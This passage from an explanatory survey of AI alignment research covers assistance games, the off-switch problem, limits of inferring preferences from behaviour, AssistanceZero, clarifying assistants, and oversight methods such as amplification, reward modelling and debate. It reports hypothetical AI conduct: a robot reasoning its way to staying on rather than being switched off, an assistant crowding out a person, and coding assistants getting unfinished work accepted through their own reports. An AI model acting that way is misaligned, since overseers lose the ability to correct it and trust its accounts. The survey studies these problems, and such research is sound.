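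If the robot learns what people want, the outcome is good, but it may finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which a robot considers three possible goals, that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmer lunges for the off switch, it learns that blue was wrong. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals might be better than guessing between the other two. But the robot would do better still, by its own reckoning, to stay on, find out that people's favourite colour is red, and make red paperclips. Because it considers only these three goals, no evidence can lead it to conclude that people never wanted a universe full of office supplies.

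Yudkowsky argues that designers cannot keep a robot dependent on people by making it unable to learn the goal from watching them. The robot has a reason to leave decisions to people only if it believes that their behaviour tracks the right goal, and if it believes that, it can learn the goal from their behaviour.

In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that a robot can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a probability of zero. If the prior excludes the exact truth but includes a goal close enough to yield 99.9% of the possible value, people would probably still be far better off than on their own. He added that people may want to stop a robot even when it is only watching, for instance if it is blocking a railway line. The off-switch argument therefore applies to watching too, unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless.

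Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thought that any rule for learning values that anyone can currently write would lead the robot to a goal far from what people want. A perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction, but the same machine would not accept correction if a line of its rule were wrong.

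Russell's point about watching seems correct for a robot with a good model, but the earlier limit on ε still applies. With equal stakes, a robot that is 99.9% sure that watching is harmless will let a person decide only if that person errs less than once in a thousand decisions. His defence of a nearly correct prior also works only if the robot's prior is in fact nearly correct. Astral Codex Ten identified the main question as whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that no evidence would correct. That depends on what the robot can learn about those goals from people's behaviour.

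### What behaviour cannot settle

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many rewards can explain the same optimal behaviour. Watching the person in more varied situations removes much of that ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that if the person may be irrational, there is a worse ambiguity that no amount of observation removes.

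They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. To give it every advantage, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose that this behaviour includes mopping the office every evening. At least three pairs fit it perfectly:

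| How the manager plans | What the manager wants |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | Nothing: every action is worth 0 |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what the manager does: those actions are worth 1 and all others 0 |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The opposite: what the manager does is worth −1 and everything else 0 |

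A robot that accepted the top row would have no reason to help with anything. If it accepted the middle row, it would treat every mistake the manager makes as something to preserve. If it accepted the bottom row, it would prevent the mopping.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward yields a program for the manager's behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table, so none of the three can be much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. For every sensible pair, there is also an equally simple one that reverses both parts, in which the manager wants dirty floors and gets every decision wrong.

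They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to include people's biases in detail. For example, thinking about the digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't prove this claim about complexity, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

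The earlier calculations about mopping assumed a planner. With β = 1, seeing the manager mop once raised the probability that floors mattered most from 0.3 to 0.54. With β = −1, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, the same observation lowers it to about 0.14. The robot cannot determine which β to use from the mopping alone.

In CIRL the person can teach the robot, but the robot must still make assumptions about the person. Lessons and statements such as "I care about the floors" are also behaviour, and the robot can learn from them only if it assumes that the person is trying to inform it and is reasonably good at doing so.

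### A theory of mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann saw some hope of solving the problem. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. If designers could identify a small set of these *normative assumptions*, the robot might learn the rest by observing people. Armstrong and Mindermann point to early work in which the robot first models the person as a noisily rational planner, then adjusts the model to fit the person's systematic biases.

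Even the modest assumption that people choose better actions more often than worse ones rules out a manager who wants dirty floors, but it doesn't solve the problem of systematic mistakes. Suppose that the manager cares about the back room but always forgets it. The robot models the manager as noisily rational with β = 1, and assumes that cleaning the room is worth 2 if the manager cares about it and 1 if not, with the values reversed for skipping it. Each evening the manager skips the room, the robot multiplies the odds that the manager doesn't care by e, about 2.7. If it starts with even odds, it is about 99% sure after five evenings that the manager doesn't care, and more evenings like these only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

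Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* sets aside every practical limitation to show how much depends on what the robot assumes about the human. In his version of the problem, the robot has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

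Christiano argued that the robot needs a theory of human mistakes because people want machines that make better decisions than they do. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only reproduce the person's decisions, mistakes included. To do better, the robot must use a theory of mistakes to decide which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Ordinary machine learning is little help, because it rewards models for accurate prediction, and accuracy doesn't separate the good parts of a decision from the bad. Christiano expected normal progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour but leave this problem unsolved.

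He accepted that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The problem is therefore less serious for everyday assistants. It also means that goal inference and human supervision run into difficulty on the same complex tasks. In both, people's choices are unreliable evidence, and the machine can learn from them only if it has an accurate model of how they are unreliable. RLHF has the same weakness, since its reward model also depends on a very simple model of the human.

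### Is the person teaching?

One part of the human model matters especially for CIRL, which is whether the person is teaching or simply doing the task. Milli and Dragan call these *pedagogic* and *literal* behaviour, and they proved which mistake is worse. In any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A teaching person and a robot that expects teaching
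2. A teaching person and a literal robot
3. A literal person and a literal robot
4. A literal person and a robot that expects teaching

The proof takes three steps. The robot that expects teaching is the best partner for a teaching person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The teaching person has adapted to the literal robot, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

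The people in Milli and Dragan's data moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Some of the people knew that another person would learn from their path, but the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixed population, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of that first robot's poor results with real people, who evidently depart from the model in other ways too.

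A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, retold here with office chores. The manager cares most about floors on three days, and mops on two of them and cleans the kitchen on the other. The manager cares most about desks on six days, and cleans the kitchen on two of them and tidies desks on the other four. Under an accurate model, the manager cleans the kitchen a third of the time with either goal. Under a worse model, the manager does so two thirds of the time when desks matter most, which makes the nine observed actions a quarter as likely.

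Mopping and tidying reveal the goal under both models, so only the three kitchen days are in doubt. On those days the accurate model, starting from even odds, gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so the correct sequence of goals gets a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. The worse model gives desks a probability of 2/3, so the correct sequence gets 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. The worse model scores higher because its error happens to offset the robot's error in assuming that the two goals were equally common, when desks mattered on twice as many days.

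In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gave a different reason for a robot to expect teaching. They argue that a robot that expects it responds more strongly to people's cues, which gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their block-building task, for example, someone who wanted the first shape could not get it from a literal robot that strongly expected the rival shape, but could get it from a robot that expected teaching.

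Both arguments hold in that task. If the first shape is the right one 20% of the time, and the robot knows this, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

The 60% comes from people who want the rival shape but happen to start at the side, which the robot takes as a request for the first shape. If the robot expects people to teach it, those who know the code get full control, but the robot becomes less useful to everyone else. This assumption might suit a trained operator better than the public.

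The code also depends on how the robot models the person's reasoning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person expects a literal robot whose actions only loosely follow its beliefs. At their setting, with an initial belief of 0.2, a person who wants the first shape expects to gain about 0.9 points by starting at the side. If the imagined robot is ten times more decisive, that advantage shrinks to about 0.0025 points, and the actual robot has to assume that people notice such a small difference.

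### People without a fixed reward function

All of this work assumes there is a θ to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this assumption as part of what they call the *preferentist* approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) restates the approach as three beliefs: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. It adds that current methods for training language models treat preferences as uniform and static.

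Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference leaves out most of the meaning of a value. A manager may keep a colleague's papers out of respect, fear or habit, and the choice looks the same in each case. They also argue that some values may not be measurable on a common scale, that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

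Some evidence suggests that people's values are less settled than θ implies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A robot's questions may therefore partly determine the answers such people give.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this criticism directly to assistance games. Spizzirri argues that treating a person's values as an unknown utility function makes a false claim about what values are. A robot could keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on all of them, but it would still have to pick one of the remaining options, and that choice weighs the objectives against each other.

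Spizzirri also argues that AI systems change the meaning of the values they learned. Suppose an assistant learns to obtain consent, which its designers understood as explicit approval. As it becomes part of its users' lives, they approve things they would otherwise have refused, because they trust it. The question of whether this still counts as consent did not arise when the designers wrote the specification. Spizzirri concludes that the danger comes from closing a specification to revision rather than from having one. A CIRL robot is only partly open to revision. It keeps revising its belief about θ, but its designers have fixed the set of possible goals and the human model.

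The criticism is much weaker for limited tasks than for a robot that is supposed to learn what a person wants in the very long run and pursue it alone. Someone who wants an appointment on Tuesday has a definite preference while the task lasts, and Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a tool with a bounded task and outside monitoring.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. An office robot under such standards would keep a colleague's papers even if its manager wanted them gone. The robot would no longer need to find a single hidden reward function, but people would still have to judge whether it met the standards. When they cannot follow its work, they face the competence version of scalable supervision again.

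## Building machines that play assistance games

A robot with a sensible model of people still has to work out what to do. The method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 could do this for only a handful of goals, because the coordinator's options grow exponentially with the number of goals. Researchers spent the next decade looking for ways around this limit.

### Cooking by hints

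Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the coordinator with a model from cognitive science of how people teach. Their human is noisily rational, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's belief b about the goal:

P(aᴴ | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

The robot uses this formula to update b. The definition is circular, because the human's choice depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and the robot's conclusion depends on how the human chooses. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step of the task, looking for a rule for the human's choices and a robot interpretation of them that are consistent with each other.

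The test was a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, where a person wants either soup or salad and only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. The person waits for a turn, whereas someone making salad would have chopped spinach. A robot that uses standard IRL does not infer the person's goal from this wait, but one that expects the person to teach it infers that they want soup, and the two finish the recipe.

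With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Reliability of the person | Standard IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

CIRL barely helps at β = 1, because a hint from someone who acts almost at random carries little information. The simulated people also followed exactly the model the robot assumed, which real cooks would not. The method still has to solve something like a POMDP, which is hard in general.

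### Using what the human knows

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most of the coordinator's work was unnecessary. Suppose one possible plan for the robot is "prepare meat now, then add bread if the person prepares bread, or tomatoes if they prepare tomatoes". The person knows θ, so for each θ the planner can calculate the person's best reply to that plan and ignore their other replies. With four actions and ten goals, the planner compares 40 values per plan in each state of the kitchen, whereas the coordinator had to consider more than a million rules for the person.

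Let V_σ(s) be the expected total reward from following plan σ in state s, where s includes θ. Then

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_σ′(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and σ′ is what remains of the plan after the person takes action aᴴ. Malik and colleagues proved that this calculation still finds the best policy and cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of about |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The planner can also handle people who make mistakes by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely each one is.

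One test of the new method for solving assistance games was a cooking game in which each player adds one ingredient per turn, or none. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding ingredients made the game harder to solve than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds. Approximate planners based on the same idea handled seven ingredients and solved one game with about ten billion states. But these were still small tasks. In a second game, in which a person and a Mars rover take turns steering around a 5 × 5 grid, planning two moves for each player took up to two hours.

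In the cooking game, CIRL pairs always made the right recipe, while IRL pairs failed up to half the time. When the choice is between soup and a sandwich, a CIRL human who wants soup adds tomatoes immediately. One who wants a sandwich waits a turn because adding any ingredient might mislead the robot, though waiting would be pointless for someone cooking alone.

Most of this gain seems to come from the person's teaching rather than from the robot expecting to be taught. With four recipes, a perfectly rational person who taught succeeded every time, even with a robot that expected an ordinary expert. When the person didn't teach, the CIRL robot succeeded 74% of the time and the other robot 70%.

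Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The CIRL robot did clearly better only with five recipes, the largest number they tried, though 10 of the 12 people preferred it. The experimenters had told everyone which robot was designed to be taught, so the study doesn't show that people would teach the robot unprompted.

In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gave a much faster algorithm for games in which every goal has a clear signal that the person can give without any loss. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. It first checks that the game is of this kind. For other games, they still consider exact planning too slow to do while the robot is working.

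### A house in Minecraft

Before 2025, experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The players can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. They share a reward of +1 for each correct change to the building and −1 for each wrong one.

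The houses come from an existing collection designed by people, so they have regularities, such as walls and roofs, that an assistant can learn. The assistant can do some jobs with little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it needs to know much more to add decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to work with it as well as possible. This reduces the game to a POMDP with one decision-maker. It is only half of a CIRL solution because it doesn't determine how the person should teach the assistant.

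The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it built none of the house. The best of many variants built 7%. The researchers blame the noisy reward, which depends on the person's moves as well as the assistant's and can be negative even for a sensible guess. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it learns not to build. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

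### Predicting, then planning

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns, and in an assistance game both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero fills the gap with a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

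- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each kind of block in each cell of the finished house
- a probability for each action the person could take next

The network makes 10^400 possible goals manageable by predicting ten block probabilities for each of 1,100 cells instead of listing whole houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the immediate reward for any move, because a move changes at most one cell. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that a cell should hold wood and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chances were 40% and 60%, the expected reward would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch.

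During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each move. Each has three stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current history h, the program picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of that action in the search so far, π is the network's probability for it, N(h) counts all the actions tried at h, and N(h, a) counts the times the program tried a. The constant c sets how much the search favours promising actions it has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the next state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house. It repeats this until it reaches a history that is new to the search.
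2. *Expansion.* The network produces its four outputs for the new history.
3. *Backup.* The program adds the rewards along the path to the network's estimate of the rest, and uses the total to update Q for every action on the path.

The assistant then favours the actions the search tried most often. Afterwards, training moves the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices and its reward estimate towards the reward that followed. Training also corrects the network's predictions of the blueprint and the person's moves using the real ones, which are available because the game is simulated.

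Working with the same simulated person with whom PPO had failed, the assistant built 27% of the house. The person needed 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone, and the pair completed more of the house. The assistant did equally well without the search, using only the network's action probabilities, so the search matters mainly during training.

### Imitating the builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if real people behave similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant. They then compared eight models of the builder. The best of each type did as follows, where a lower prediction error means that the model predicts people's actions better:

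| Model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built far more efficiently than people do. One of them, which approximated noisy rationality, the usual assumption in research on CIRL, predicted people worst, with an error of 12.23. The imitators predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind people's pace. The third type starts from an imitator and searches for actions that are both human-like and rewarding. It matched people's pace and generally produced the best assistants, while the reward-maximisers produced the worst.

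### Playing with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained roughly the way companies train commercial ones. One resembled the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. It learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next move, and acted when it was confident. The other started from this model and learned to imitate a human assistant from recordings, much as language models learn from written examples before RLHF. AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179, while each of the other two reduced them only to about 240.

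The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions, so more data might have narrowed the gap. There was also no comparison with RLHF, so the claim that assistance games improve on it remains untested here. There was a fair reason to leave RLHF out, since more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear how a rater could judge whether stepping left is better than stepping up.

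Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders and without being told which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

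### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The players' actions would be chat messages, and θ would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play a person with a task. Another would read the task description and judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. It would gain little by deceiving the simulated person, because the judge would still give it a low score.

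Other researchers have left the language model unchanged and added a record of what the user might want. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a known list. A shopper may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must not contain dairy. Their system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals in plain words, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest, in one version by comparing them in pairs. They tested it on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, with simulated conversations and a language model as the main judge. They report that it served users' wishes better than systems without an explicit record of goals.

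Hadfield-Menell, a co-author, had earlier worried that a robot can never learn about a consideration its designers left out of Θ. GOOD partly addresses this because it can add goals during a conversation, but only goals that the language model generates.

An assistant that is unsure of the goal also has to decide whether a question is worth the user's time. The calculation starts out like the one for Christiano's delivery robot. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure of the right answer, which is worth 1, and asking a question reduces that value by c. Asking first is then worth 1 − c, so the assistant should ask if c is below 0.4. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also reduces the value by c, answering at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4(1 − c) = 1 − 0.4c. This is better than asking first, as long as the wrong answer does no harm before the user corrects it.

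*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison. A language model lists and weights possible intentions, simulates the user's reply to each candidate question, and estimates how much the reply would improve its answer. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. On a set of ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its answers.

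Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way. They asked fewer clarifying questions as the researchers increased their reasoning effort, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing an answer. However, all the users in the main experiments were language models, and REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead.

Helpers that watch and never ask also risk committing too early. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that infers which two coloured blocks a simulated person wants to put together. The test measures how much sooner the person finishes, so the helper scores worse if it waits too long or starts on the wrong blocks.

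Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The assistant learns from programs people wrote to complete the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimates how likely each continuation was, and the assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is one half and each word is 90% likely, the stretch is six words long. If the fourth word is only 30% likely, the stretch ends after three words.

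The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With a language model as the programmer, the assistant nearly tripled the average success rate on hard coding problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### What people still had to judge

These methods needed little human effort. AssistanceZero learned from 18 recorded sessions, Ellis and colleagues used existing code and no ratings, and REVOIR reduced the number of questions without any training. But for AssistanceZero, much of the reduction in effort came from having the blueprints, which let a program score every block during training without anyone inspecting a house. Scalable supervision, in the sense of reducing human effort, is about tasks that have no such automatic score.

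None of the experiments with people tested the competence version, because nobody had to correct work they couldn't understand. The cooks knew their recipes, and the Minecraft players could compare the house with the blueprint. Someone who can recognise a wrong block can correct it, and a good assistant will learn from the correction.

Coding assistants come closer to that situation. *SWE-Journey* (2026) tests thirteen of them in long sessions with a simulated user who has a hidden checklist of subtasks. The user can run hidden tests, but some versions of the user decide whether a subtask is done from their own impression or the assistant's report. An assistant may therefore get unfinished work accepted.

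Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal includes a possible remedy for code. The reward would depend on tests the user can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice. Somebody would still have to write tests that catch those bugs. For tasks without tests, the judge would be another language model, as capable as the assistant, and people would need a way to know whether to trust its verdicts.

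## Using AI systems to help people judge

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed several methods that give a person AI helpers for supervising work the person cannot judge alone. These methods aim to make the person's judgment good enough to train on, whereas a CIRL robot tries to infer from the person's actions what they want.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. No one can take in everything that matters, so an unaided person's verdict would be a poor training signal. Developers could wait to see how each design worked out, but they would get new data only after ten years.

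### Splitting a question into parts

A person who can't answer a question may still be able to split it into easier ones. The transit question splits into the usefulness, cost and risks of each design, and cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption. In *iterated amplification*, a person H does this with the help of several copies of the current model X. Training repeats four steps:

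1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H may then ask others, which can depend on the answers so far.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that answer directly, without the splitting.

As X improves, so does the team made up of H and the copies of X, and X learns from the better team. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's part and produces most of the training examples.

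AlphaZero improves in a similar way, by imitating the results of its own search, but the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas amplification has no standard outside the team for whether an answer is good.

An example adapted from one of Christiano and colleagues' test tasks shows two rounds. Five people share an office key, and a list shows who passes it to whom each evening: Ana to Cem, Cem to Eve, Eve to Bo, Bo to Dee, and Dee to Ana. Ana has the key today, and H wants to know who will have it in four days. H can look up at most two entries or ask X at most two questions.

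In round 1, X is still untrained, so H answers only two-day questions, using the list. Ana passes the key to Cem and Cem passes it to Eve, so Eve has it after two days. X trains on many such answers until it can answer two-day questions directly.

*Round 2.* H asks X who will have the key two days after Ana, and X answers Eve. H asks who will have it two days after Eve, and X answers Dee. H therefore answers Dee, and X trains on four-day answers like this one.

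Each further round doubles the number of days. After six rounds, X can answer 64-day questions, although H has never combined more than two facts.

Errors can build up in the same way. Suppose H makes no mistakes, but X fails to reproduce the team's answer 1% of the time. X then gets 99% of two-day questions right. It gets a four-day question right only if two earlier answers and the new copy are all right, which happens 0.99³, or about 97%, of the time. After six rounds, the figure is 0.99⁶³, or about 53%, if errors are independent and never cancel out. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the team was also slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below, though X still learned the tasks.

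More practice can reduce this kind of error, but it doesn't help if H splits the question wrongly. Suppose the key stays where it is on Sundays and H forgets this. X will then learn the wrong answers, however long it trains.

The method assumes that H and several copies of X can do better together than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that even a small improvement is enough, because X can learn from any team that is better than itself. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite conflicts of interest that copies of X would not have.

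But when a task is split up, the subtasks can miss its purpose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

H never has to write down the goal, but has to apply it when combining answers. In the transit example, H must decide how much disruption a cheaper design is worth. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments along with the skills. They present amplification, which gives the person help and then asks for their judgment, as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, including CIRL. On such hard tasks, inverse reinforcement learning would face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described: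 behaviour alone cannot confirm a model of people's limitations.

### Helpers that evaluate

Leike and colleagues proposed a related method, *recursive reward modelling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge. A₁ then helps them evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

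To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, a person would have to read and rate whole novels. AI helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and people can train helpers to do them in the usual way. The person uses the helpers' reports to rate the novel, and a reward model learns from the ratings.

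Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of amplification that uses a learned reward instead of the imitation that Christiano and colleagues used. The agent can therefore look for novels that the person and helpers rate highly, including ones they could not have written. But the agent can also exploit anything they fail to check. For example, if no helper looks for copying, the reworded plagiarism that worried Taylor and colleagues could earn a high rating. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of checks and another point out what the list leaves out.

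They left open whether the mistakes of one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. If designers could keep the errors small at every level, they could argue by induction that the whole series of agents was safe, because people can check A₁ and each agent helps them check its successor.

The user may have only an implicit idea of a good novel, but must be able to recognise one using the helpers' reports. Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from such feedback. They expect the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level and leave more of the details to the helpers.

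### Two AI systems argue

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, the person's help comes from an opponent. The game has three stages:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses.

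Suppose someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut that, Bob wins. After training, the developers can skip the argument and use only the opening answer.

The debaters follow a single line of argument, in which each statement attacks the one before, rather than listing everything in favour of each place. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end to see who won. The same network can play both sides, so that neither debater is too strong for the other to refute.

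The debate method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Debate also requires the judge to know what they want once they have the relevant facts. In the holiday example, the person must be able to say which of two destinations they prefer. The method does not infer this preference from their earlier trips.

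### What a limited judge could check in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve, to estimate how much debate could extend a judge's reach. Their judge is a program H that runs in *polynomial time*. If a question has length n, the number of steps grows like n² or n³, for example, and does not double with every added symbol. They compared three kinds of supervision:

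- The judge answers the question alone. This works for the class of problems called P.
- A machine proposes a solution and the judge checks it. This works for the class NP. An example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a trip, but anyone can quickly check one.
- Two perfect debaters argue, with a number of turns that may grow polynomially with n. This works for PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

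Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The proof that debate reaches it is short, because any problem in PSPACE can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that Alice can always win the debate. She has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H decides in her favour.

Counting prime numbers shows how it works. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice splits that range too, claiming 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob again picks the second figure. After a few more splits, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. For numbers up to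 a million, 20 splits would be enough. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check whether one number is prime.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and 3 more to check it. In theory, then, debate also helps with the cost version of scalable supervision.

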